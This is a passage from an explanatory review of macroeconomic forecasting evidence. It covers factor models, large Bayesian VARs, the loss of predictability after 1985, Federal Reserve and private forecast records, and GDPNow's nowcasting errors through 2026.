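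The size of the gains is uncertain. The 43% reduction for industrial production at 12 months has a standard error of 27 percentage points. The benchmark was also a direct autoregression. Iterated autoregressions did about 10% better at 24 months in Marcellino and colleagues' test, so an iterated benchmark would probably have reduced most of these gains without eliminating them.

### Growth over two years and growth two years from now

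Stock and Watson forecast total growth over the next 6, 12 or 24 months, which includes the months just ahead. The GDP tests in which the gains vanished after a quarter or two generally scored only growth in the final quarter. The table shows the effect of this difference in the earlier example, where a predictor keeps 0.6 of its value each quarter. It gives the share of the squared error from forecasting average growth that is removed by using the predictor's current value.

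| Quarters ahead | Growth in that quarter alone | Growth over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 7% |

Some of the disagreement between the tests may therefore come from the choice of target. But the choice of target can't explain gains that increase with the horizon, since even in the right-hand column the gains eventually shrink. For industrial production, the autoregression's RMSFE was 4.9% of output over 12 months and 7.5% over 24, so its MSFE was about 24 and 56. The factors reduced the 12-month MSFE by 43%, or about 10. If they had contained no information about the second year, and the errors in the two years were unrelated, the 24-month MSFE would have fallen by only 10/56, or 18%. It fell by 43%, so the data probably contained information about growth more than a year away.

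### Interest rates and the second factor

Stock and Watson also repeated the test with a fixed number of factors, which helps show which factors contain that information. With one factor, the MSFE for industrial production was 6% higher than the autoregression's at 12 months and 12% higher at 24 months. With two factors, it was 37% lower at 12 months and 24% lower at 24 months, and with three it was 44% and 42% lower.

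Over the whole sample, the first factor moved mainly with output and employment. The second moved with interest-rate spreads, unemployment and the share of industrial capacity in use, and the third with interest rates. These descriptions are approximate because Stock and Watson re-estimated the factors every month. Still, the factor that best measured current activity was almost useless for forecasting a year ahead, and most of the gain came from factors related to interest rates. This fits the theory, in which predictors that move at the same time as the target lose forecasting power further ahead, but leading predictors do not.

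The leading-indicator model failed at 24 months even though it also contained the term spread. One likely reason is estimation error. Its equation had at least 11 coefficients for the indicators, while an equation with two factors had only two for the factors. When the forecasts began in 1970, the regressions used ten years of data, which contained only five separate two-year periods. The factors may have helped mostly by summarising the interest-rate data with fewer coefficients.

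Stock and Watson may not have needed all 215 series. When they used only the 149 with complete histories, the average relative MSFE for the four activity measures rose from 0.68 to 0.73 at 12 months but fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, at 24 months.

The inflation results also suggest that choosing the right series matters more than having the most. A single factor, combined with past inflation, reduced the MSFE for the four price measures by 15% to 29% at six months and by 27% to 40% at 24 months. Without past inflation, the factor forecasts of prices were worse than the autoregression. In *Forecasting Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 1999), an index of 61 measures of economic activity had an MSFE 12 months ahead about 10% below the best result from the 215 series.

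### Most of the gains disappear after 1985

American growth and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, ran a similar test on 131 monthly series and scored the forecasts for the periods before and after the change separately. Each forecast used only the latest ten years of data. The table gives the MSFE of an autoregression with added factors, divided by the MSFE of the same autoregression without them.

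| Target and period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1971–1984 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Industrial production, 1985–2002 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Employment, 1971–1984 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Employment, 1985–2002 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment rate, 1971–1984 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Unemployment rate, 1985–2002 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
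| Consumer prices, 1971–1984 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Consumer prices, 1985–2002 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Before 1985, the factors helped much more at 12 months than at one month for all four targets. After 1985, they did worse at 12 months than at one month for all four, and at 12 months they still improved only the unemployment forecasts. The tendency of extra variables to help less in longer forecasts may therefore be more a feature of recent decades than a general rule.

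This change does not show up in averages over the whole period because the early errors were much larger. For industrial production over 12 months, a forecast of constant growth had an MSFE of 43 before 1985 and 11 afterwards.

D'Agostino and colleagues also tested whether smaller shocks or weaker relationships between the series caused the loss of accuracy. They estimated a VAR with three factors for each period, then simulated data using the coefficients from one period and the shocks from the other. For industrial production, the MSFE relative to a naive forecast was 0.83 with early coefficients and early shocks, and 1.00 with late coefficients and late shocks. It was 0.60 with early coefficients and late shocks, and 0.97 with late coefficients and early shocks. The loss came mainly from changes in how the series were related.

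In an earlier version of the paper, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico linked the decline for real activity to the term spread, which no longer predicted real activity well, and the decline for inflation to measures of activity, especially in housing. The term spread and building permits are two of the most plausible sources of information about the year ahead, yet their record is uneven.

Their results also suggest that using many variables still helped a little after 1985. Besides the factor model, they tested an average of 130 forecasts, each from an autoregression with one other series added. In 1985–2002 this average had a lower MSFE than the plain autoregression for industrial production, personal income, employment and unemployment at every horizon. The reductions were 2% to 5% at one month and 1% to 5% at 12 months. These small gains suggest that the factor model's losses came partly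 from estimating its coefficients on only ten years of data.

However, longer estimation windows don't restore the old gains. *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2012) used windows of about 25 years to forecast 143 targets over 1985 to 2008. It compared five factors, estimated from 109 quarterly series, with an autoregression. The factors had the lower RMSFE for 85 targets one quarter ahead, 59 two quarters ahead and 53 four quarters ahead.

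The typical difference was small. For the median target, the autoregression's RMSFE was 0.7% higher than the factor model's one quarter ahead and 2% lower four quarters ahead. But for the 5% of targets that gained most from the factors, the autoregression's RMSFE four quarters ahead was at least 11% higher.

Stock and Watson also looked for useful information beyond the first five principal components. Using 50 components raised the median RMSFE by 11% one quarter ahead and by 7% four quarters ahead. They then tried four methods that drop the weaker components or reduce their weight, including averages over many possible models. These did 1% to 5% worse at the median than the five components, depending on the method and horizon. Any useful information in the large data set was therefore mostly in a few movements that many variables shared.

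Most of these tests used revised data, but revisions probably don't explain the decline. In *Have economic models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed over time, and when?* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2010), the relative accuracy of models changed dramatically on both revised and real-time data. Most predictors of output growth stopped working in the mid-1970s and were "essentially useless" in the last two decades of the sample. The mid-1970s is about ten years before the date D'Agostino and colleagues used to split their sample, so the timing of the decline is uncertain.

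Another approach is to find the furthest horizon at which a forecast has any value, then check whether more data extend it. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* found that factors improved short-horizon forecasts of output and investment growth, but found no evidence that they extended the furthest useful horizon.

The loss of accuracy may not be permanent. In Castle and colleagues' test, four factors lowered the RMSFE for American GDP growth in 2007–2011 even eight quarters ahead. The years before 1985 also included several deep recessions, so how much a large data set helps at longer horizons may depend on how turbulent the economy is.

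### Eighty-one British series, and three

Artis, Banerjee and Marcellino (2001), in *Factor forecasts for the UK*, found gains at long horizons. They used 81 monthly series to forecast three measures of British activity from 1985 to early 1998. They estimated the factors once from all 81 series and once from the 34 with complete histories, and compared both sets of forecasts with those from a three-variable VAR. The table gives MSFEs relative to an autoregression.

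| Method | Industrial production, 12 months | 24 months | Retail sales, 12 months | 24 months | Unemployment rate, 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors from 81 series | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Factors from 34 series | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Three-variable VAR | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

At 12 months, the larger data set did better than the smaller one for all three targets, and at 24 months it still did better for retail sales and unemployment. The 12-month results are some of the most direct evidence that adding series can improve a year-ahead forecast, although the extra 47 series may have helped because of what they measured rather than their number. The estimates are imprecise, and among the 12-month gains from 81 series, only the one for unemployment is more than twice its standard error.

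The VAR for unemployment contained only unemployment, consumer prices and a short-term interest rate, but it was more accurate than the factor forecasts at both horizons. Its MSFE two years ahead was 37% below the autoregression's. The unemployment rate moves slowly, so according to the theory it can be forecast usefully far ahead, and a few well-chosen variables were enough to do this.

The largest gains were for prices. With one factor and intercept correction, the MSFE for consumer prices was lower than the autoregression's by 40% at six months and 59% at 24 months. These figures are for the best of more than 30 methods, so they overstate the gain. For two of the three price measures, the second-best method was often a differenced autoregression with no other variables. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adapting to a change in average inflation.

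Artis and colleagues also forecast financial series. None of their methods beat the autoregression for share prices at any horizon. For a short-term interest rate and the dollar exchange rate, the best factor models reduced the MSFE by about 5% to 10% at 6 and 12 months. At 24 months, they reduced it by 48% for the interest rate and 24% for the exchange rate. These too are the best results from a long list.

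### Large Bayesian VARs

Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, showed that adding variables to a small VAR can improve its forecasts, provided the prior pulls the coefficients more strongly towards its starting assumption as the model grows.

Their model with 131 variables clearly beat those with three and seven, but one with 20 did about as well. As with nowcasts, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of variables to about 20. The result also depends on how the forecaster sets the prior. In another test, McCracken and colleagues' larger VAR did worse a year ahead than their smaller one.

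The software company Aptech repeated the exercise on FRED-MD, a standard database of monthly American series, with data up to January 2026. Aptech's *Replication* reports that accuracy did not fall as the model grew from 3 to 68 variables. This shows that shrinkage can keep extra variables from reducing accuracy, but not that the variables improve it.

### British inflation after the pandemic

Pesaran and Smith tested a large set of predictors on the rise in British inflation, which reached 10.2% in early 2023. They forecast four-quarter inflation for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023. A forecast made one quarter ahead therefore included three quarters of price changes that had already happened, while one made four quarters ahead included none.

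The 52 candidate predictors were 26 series and the latest change in each. The lasso selected from these, as did a second method that tests the candidates one at a time and keeps those with a t-value above 3.3. This high threshold is meant to limit chance selections. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past inflation only | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
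| Past British and foreign inflation | 0.79 | 1.38 | 2.99 |
| Lasso | 0.97 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| Past inflation, plus variables that pass the test | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| British and foreign inflation, plus variables that pass the test | 0.79 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| British and foreign inflation, plus lasso | 0.88 | 2.92 | 4.50 |

The forecast with the lowest error four quarters ahead used past inflation and the candidate variables that passed a test. This method reduced the RMSFE by 24% at that horizon but didn't help at one or two quarters. The large set of candidates therefore appears to have helped only at the longest horizon.

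This evidence is weak, though. It covers only 13 quarters, and the method did well largely because of one very high forecast, for the second quarter of 2022. A year earlier, the test had selected 12 extra variables, up from three in the previous quarter. When Pesaran and Smith started from both British and foreign inflation, adding variables that passed the same test raised the four-quarter error from 2.99 to 3.25.

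Foreign inflation, measured as an average across other countries weighted by their trade with Britain, was more reliable. Adding this one series to past British inflation lowered the RMSFE by 14% for forecasts one and two quarters ahead and by 8% for forecasts four quarters ahead.

Pesaran and Smith also used oil prices to show the difference between explaining inflation and forecasting it. In an equation for 1979–2022, the change in the oil price during the same quarter had a t-value of 3.9. When they replaced it with the previous quarter's change, which a forecaster would have known, the t-value fell to 1.4.

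### Credit conditions and the risk of a bad year

All these tests measure the accuracy of central forecasts, but some variables may be better at predicting how uncertain the outlook is. Suppose growth over the next year averages 2% whether credit is easy or tight, but its standard deviation is 2 percentage points when credit is easy and 3 when it is tight. Knowing credit conditions wouldn't change the central forecast or reduce its MSFE. But if growth follows a normal distribution, the chance that output falls is 16% when credit is easy and 25% when it is tight.

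Economists often summarise this danger as growth-at-risk, the rate that growth should fall below only one time in 20. In the example, it is −1.3% with easy credit and −2.9% with tight credit. Financial indicators improved Carriero and colleagues' estimates of this rate, but only for the current quarter. The closest evidence for a year ahead comes from McCracken and colleagues, whose larger VAR described the range of outcomes better than their smaller one.

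Claims about such rare outcomes are hard to check. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts should contain only about four results below the one-in-20 rate, and all four could come from the same recession. A variable that happened to predict that recession would look like a good guide to risk in general.

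## Records of forecasts made in real time

Forecasters who publish an estimate before the outcome is known lack the hindsight of researchers who test a model on old data, who already know which recessions happened and which methods have worked. Some of these forecasters also use far more information than any model in those tests.

One of the longest records comes from the Federal Reserve Board's staff. They write a confidential forecast, long known as the Greenbook, before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, about every six weeks. The Fed releases each forecast after about five years. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed now runs, provides a similar record for private economists. It collects their forecasts in the second month of each quarter.

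### Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters

*Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) compares both sets of forecasts with a forecast of constant growth. The table shows the MSFE of the staff forecast and of the survey's median forecast, each divided by the MSFE of the constant-growth forecast. Each forecast is for growth in a single quarter.

| Quarters ahead | Staff, 1974–1991 | Survey, 1974–1991 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Survey, 1992–2001 |
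|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

In the later period, both groups beat the constant-growth forecast only in the current quarter, and by so little that it could be chance. Four quarters ahead, the staff's MSFE was 29% higher than the constant-growth forecast's, which is unlikely to be chance. The staff's year-ahead forecasts became more accurate between the two periods, with the RMSFE falling from 3.1 to 2.4 percentage points, but the RMSFE of the constant-growth forecast fell further, from 3.5 to 2.1.

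Long forecasts look much better in the earlier period. Four quarters ahead, the staff's MSFE was still 20% below that of a constant-growth forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant. The contrast between horizons is also somewhat exaggerated in those years. The sample begins in late 1974, so the severe slump of that winter counts towards the current-quarter scores but not the year-ahead scores.

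The later period covers only 40 quarters, most of them in one long expansion. Nowcasting models gain most of their advantage in recessions, so results from a calm decade probably understate what forecasters can do. Growth also became less persistent. D'Agostino and Whelan estimate that the share of one quarter's deviation from average that carried over to the next fell from 0.27 to 0.12, so even a well-informed forecaster could infer little about the next quarter from the current one.

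The results for inflation were different. The forecasts were compared with a simple benchmark, average inflation over the previous four quarters. In 1992–2001 the staff's MSFE was 38% lower than the benchmark's for the current quarter and 24% lower four quarters ahead. The survey's MSFE was 15% lower than the benchmark's for the current quarter but 18% higher four quarters ahead.

### The Fed's shrinking advantage

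Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that, in forecasts through 1991, Federal Reserve staff predicted growth and inflation better than commercial forecasters. D'Agostino and Whelan repeated their main test with ten more years of data. They regressed the outcome on both the staff's forecast and the forecast from a survey of commercial forecasters, to see whether the staff's forecast contained information that the survey's lacked.

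For the current quarter, the staff's forecasts still added information about both growth and inflation. A year ahead, they no longer clearly added information about inflation. For growth, the coefficient on the staff's forecast became negative, so for a given survey forecast, a more optimistic staff forecast tended to go with lower growth. Tests on successive ten-year samples showed a gradual decline from the early 1990s, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of dates.

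Romer and Romer had attributed the Fed's forecasting advantage to its large, specialised staff. D'Agostino and Whelan think this explains the advantage in the current quarter, when many analysts can follow individual industries and allow for strikes, storms and changes in sales taxes. But the staff remained large while its advantage in forecasts a year ahead disappeared. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that this earlier advantage came from knowing more than outsiders about how much inflation the Fed would tolerate. From 1994 the Fed announced and explained its decisions, so private forecasters could use the same information.

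If that is right, the staff's old advantage at long horizons came partly from knowing about policymakers' intentions, which hardly any series on current output or sales would reveal. That knowledge is an example of the theory's exception, which is information about the future that somebody already has.

### How much came from a better estimate of the present

The economist Christopher Sims had suggested that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were good because of the effort they put into measuring the present. Faust and Wright (2009) tested this in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*. They took 145 Greenbooks from 1980 to 2000, along with the staff's database as it stood on each date, and gave the staff's estimate of the current quarter to simple statistical models. If the staff's only advantage was a better nowcast, the models should then have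 forecast later quarters as well as the staff did.

The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points at annual rates. The first autoregression uses data up to the previous quarter, and the second also uses the staff's nowcast. Inflation here is the change in the GDP deflator, the price index for everything in GDP.

| Quarters ahead | Growth: staff | Autoregression | With staff nowcast | Inflation: staff | Autoregression | With staff nowcast |
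|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 2.77 | – | 0.81 | 1.09 | – |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

For growth, the staff beat the autoregression by 22% in the current quarter and not at all in the next one. Using the staff's nowcast in the autoregression lowered its mean squared forecast error (MSFE) one quarter ahead by only about a sixth as much as the staff had lowered the MSFE in the current quarter, and four quarters ahead by about a twentieth as much. The theory for a stable economy implies this kind of rapid decay.

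Sims's suggestion fails for inflation, because what the staff knew improved their forecasts well beyond the current quarter. The staff's RMSFE was about 25% below the autoregression's both in the current quarter and four quarters ahead, and giving the autoregression the staff's nowcast closed little of the gap. Even an autoregression that used the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters had an RMSFE 16% above the staff's four quarters ahead.

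Faust and Wright also tried methods that used the whole database, which held 67 series on average. None of these forecast growth much better than the autoregression did, even for the current quarter, where the best had an RMSFE of 2.71 and the autoregression had 2.77. The methods used data only up to the previous quarter, while the staff had monthly releases for the quarter in progress. This is further evidence that a nowcast depends more on how recent the data are than on how many series it uses.

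One large-data method, Bayesian model averaging, did well for inflation, especially at longer horizons. It combines many small equations, each with one extra predictor, and gives more weight to those that fit better. Its RMSFE for deflator inflation was 3% below the autoregression's in the current quarter and 18% below four quarters ahead. However, an equal-weight average of equations with the same predictors had no advantage at four quarters. The Bayesian version also pulled its coefficients towards values estimated on data from 1947 to 1960, so some of its success may come from those values rather than from the extra series.

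The staff's scores reflect their data, models and judgement together, so Faust and Wright could show at which horizons the staff did better, but not whether this was because they had more information or used it better. The staff also base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates, which is not necessarily the path they expect.

The Fed also acts on its forecasts, which makes their accuracy harder to judge. If the staff correctly foresee a recession and the committee prevents it by cutting interest rates, the forecast was useful but counts as an error. Poor scores for forecasts a year ahead could therefore partly reflect successful policy. This matters much less for a nowcast, because interest rates take time to affect output.

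### GDPNow by days before release

GDPNow's record is easier to interpret in one respect because nobody adjusts the estimates by hand. The Atlanta Fed starts publishing nowcasts about 90 days before the first official figure and stops on the last working day with relevant data. From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, the final nowcasts missed the first official figure by 0.77 percentage points on average, with an RMSFE of 1.17.

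Those averages combine periods in which accuracy differed considerably. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) gives an average error of 0.51 points for the final nowcasts from 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 from 2021 to early 2025. Nowcasts made 20 days before the GDP release in the later, more turbulent period were only about as accurate as those made 80 days before it in the earlier, calmer period, despite drawing on 60 more days of data.

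In slides from October 2025, Higgins compared GDPNow with the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters. The table gives average absolute errors for 2021 to mid-2025, in percentage points of GDP growth.

| What they estimated | GDPNow, 20 days before | GDPNow, final | Blue Chip, 20 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| Contribution of consumer spending | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
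| Contribution of net exports | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Contribution of inventories | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Government and fixed investment | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Over the last 20 days, new data nearly halved the error for consumer spending and cut the error for inventories by about 30%, but the error for GDP growth didn't fall. If the four component errors in the final nowcasts had been unrelated, the typical GDP error would have been about 1.05 points instead of 0.65. Higgins attributes part of GDPNow's success to luck in how the errors cancelled out. Some of the cancellation is probably systematic, because an unexpected surge in imports lowers net exports and often raises inventories. The final weeks of data were still useful, though the GDP errors alone don't show it.

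GDPNow's lead over the Blue Chip survey was smaller at other times. In 2014–2019, its error 20 days ahead was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the survey. About 80 days ahead, it was moderately less accurate than professional forecasts before the pandemic and slightly more accurate afterwards. The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that the model beats professionals. The two records aren't independent, because survey respondents can consult GDPNow's public forecasts.

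### The New York Fed's incomplete record

The New York Fed archives each nowcast when the first GDP figure comes out, as Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2019) describes. Only part of Siliverstovs's test used this archive, because the nowcasts for 2002–2015 were reconstructed later. Those years include the whole 2007–2009 recession, so nearly all the model's measured advantage before the pandemic comes from nowcasts that nobody published at the time.

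The New York Fed's archive also has a two-year gap, from the model's suspension in 2021 to its relaunch. The Atlanta Fed kept publishing GDPNow during that time, and some of its largest errors date from then. For the first quarter of 2022, GDPNow's final estimate was growth of 0.4%, but BEA first reported a fall of 1.4%. Comparing the two banks' average published errors without matching the quarters would therefore favour New York.

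In 2025 the New York model had the larger errors for a time. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026), it significantly underestimated growth in the second and third quarters. One likely reason for the second-quarter error is that imports fell sharply. This added 4.8 percentage points to growth through net exports, but a fall in imports tends to lower this model's nowcast.

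### The pandemic

The pandemic shows that a nowcast's accuracy depends heavily on when in the quarter a shock arrives. These are GDPNow's final nowcasts for 2020, at annual rates.

| Quarter | Final nowcast (%) | First official figure (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Second | −32.1 | −32.9 | −0.8 |
| Third | 37.0 | 33.1 | −3.9 |
| Fourth | 7.2 | 4.0 | −3.2 |

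The first-quarter error was easily the model's largest up to then, according to the Atlanta Fed (2020). Most business closures happened in the second half of March, too late to appear in much of the data. The March jobs report, for example, measured employment before most of the closures. The second quarter had by far the deepest slump, but by late July the nowcaster had figures for most of the quarter, and the error was close to the model's long-run average.

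These four quarters account for about half of GDPNow's total squared error since 2011. Its RMSFE of 1.17 is therefore higher than the error to expect in an ordinary quarter.

The model was still inaccurate after the data returned to normal, because the pandemic had distorted its equations. For the first quarter of 2021, it estimated that state and local government spending had grown by 14.6%, whereas BEA reported 1.7%. The Atlanta Fed (2021) ran a version that reduced the pandemic's influence on some equations. It predicted GDP growth of 5.5%, compared with 7.9% from the standard model. BEA's first figure was 6.4%, so the modified version was 0.9 percentage points too low and the standard one 1.5 points too high.

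Professional forecasters didn't do much better than the model. The Atlanta Fed (2022) found that, for most components of GDP, the accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters about 75 days before the release fell by about as much as the model's. The forecasters' judgement and wider range of information didn't prevent this when the economy stopped behaving as it used to.

### Gold and medicines in early 2025

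GDPNow's nowcast for the first quarter of 2025 fell from 3.9% on 3 February to −3.7% on 1 April. The largest drop came on 28 February, when new trade figures cut the nowcast from 2.3% to −1.5%.

Owners of gold had been moving it to America in case tariffs were imposed. Monthly gold imports, normally $1 billion to $4 billion, reached $13 billion in December 2024 and about $33 billion in January. The national accounts subtract imports because the goods are also counted elsewhere in GDP, as spending, investment or additions to inventories. Gold moved from a foreign vault to an American one isn't counted elsewhere, so GDPNow subtracted it without an offsetting addition. The trade report of 28 February didn't show gold separately, and figures showing it weren't published until 6 March.

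Higgins then produced a version without gold. The Atlanta Fed says it has changed the code in the middle of a quarter only one other time, during the pandemic. The final nowcasts were −2.7% from the standard model and −1.5% from the adjusted one. BEA's first estimate was −0.3%, so gold accounts for only half of the original error.

Most of the rest came from inventories. Both versions estimated that inventories would add 0.3 points to growth, but BEA put their contribution at 2.25 points. Companies had also rushed to import medicines, and BEA judged that the usual survey of wholesalers had missed many of them. It therefore raised the March figures, a change that no outside model could have calculated from published data. Higgins cites an estimate that this change added 1.2 points to GDP growth, as much as the adjusted model's whole error.

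The adjustment also affected the next quarter. GDPNow had used a lower level of inventory investment for the first quarter than BEA did. When BEA's figure replaced this on 27 June, the second-quarter nowcast fell by about 1.1 percentage points. The final nowcast was 2.9%, and BEA's first estimate was 3.0%.

Unusually wide disagreement among private forecasters in spring 2025 had given some warning that errors would be large. Higgins estimates that, for nowcasts made 80 days ahead, disagreement on that scale goes with an error about 0.9 points larger than in 2014–2019. Disagreement doesn't indicate the direction of the error, but it can justify a wider range.

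### The shutdown, and the record to late 2026

The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 held up new data just after the third quarter had ended and delayed the first GDP figure from 30 October to 23 December. A nowcast made on 1 October was therefore made 83 days before the release, not the expected 29. When this happens, averages by days before release combine nowcasts that are not comparable.

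The missing data did surprisingly little harm to GDPNow. Its nowcast was 3.8% on 1 October and its final nowcast was 3.5%, compared with an official figure of 4.3%. By October the model already had most of the data for July and August, which in the idealised example determine nearly all of the quarter's growth. The New York Fed's model was less accurate. Its nowcast on 19 September was 2.1% (investingLive, *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%*, 2025), when GDPNow's was above 3%.

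The fourth quarter was harder to forecast. GDPNow published its first nowcast for that quarter on 23 December, only 59 days before the GDP release. Its final nowcast, quoted in Awesome Capital's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow revises Q4 GDP growth down* (2026), was 3.0%, and BEA's first figure the next day was 1.4%. The shutdown had also interrupted the government's own output, and GDPNow may have missed part of that loss because it estimates federal spending largely from past quarters. Economist Writing Every Day, which compared several forecasts two days before the release, expected higher growth, about 3.4% to 3.5%.

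The next table continues the record. The nowcasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are final, but the other two were made several weeks before the release.

| Quarter | GDPNow (%) | Date of nowcast | Early BEA figure (%) | BEA figure in November 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 19 February | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.2 | Late April | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.8 | 16 June | 1.5 | 2.2 |
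| Q3 2026 | 4.6 | 26 August | 3.4 | 4.3 |

GDPNow's average error is 1.1 points against the early figures and 1.25 against the later ones, but the revisions change how the quarters rank by accuracy. Its nowcast for the first quarter of 2026 was the most accurate of the four by the early figures and the second least accurate by the later ones. A New York Fed nowcast of 2.36% for the same quarter, reported in Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast (Q1 2026)*, was further than GDPNow's from the early figure of 1.6% but much closer to the later figure of 2.5%.
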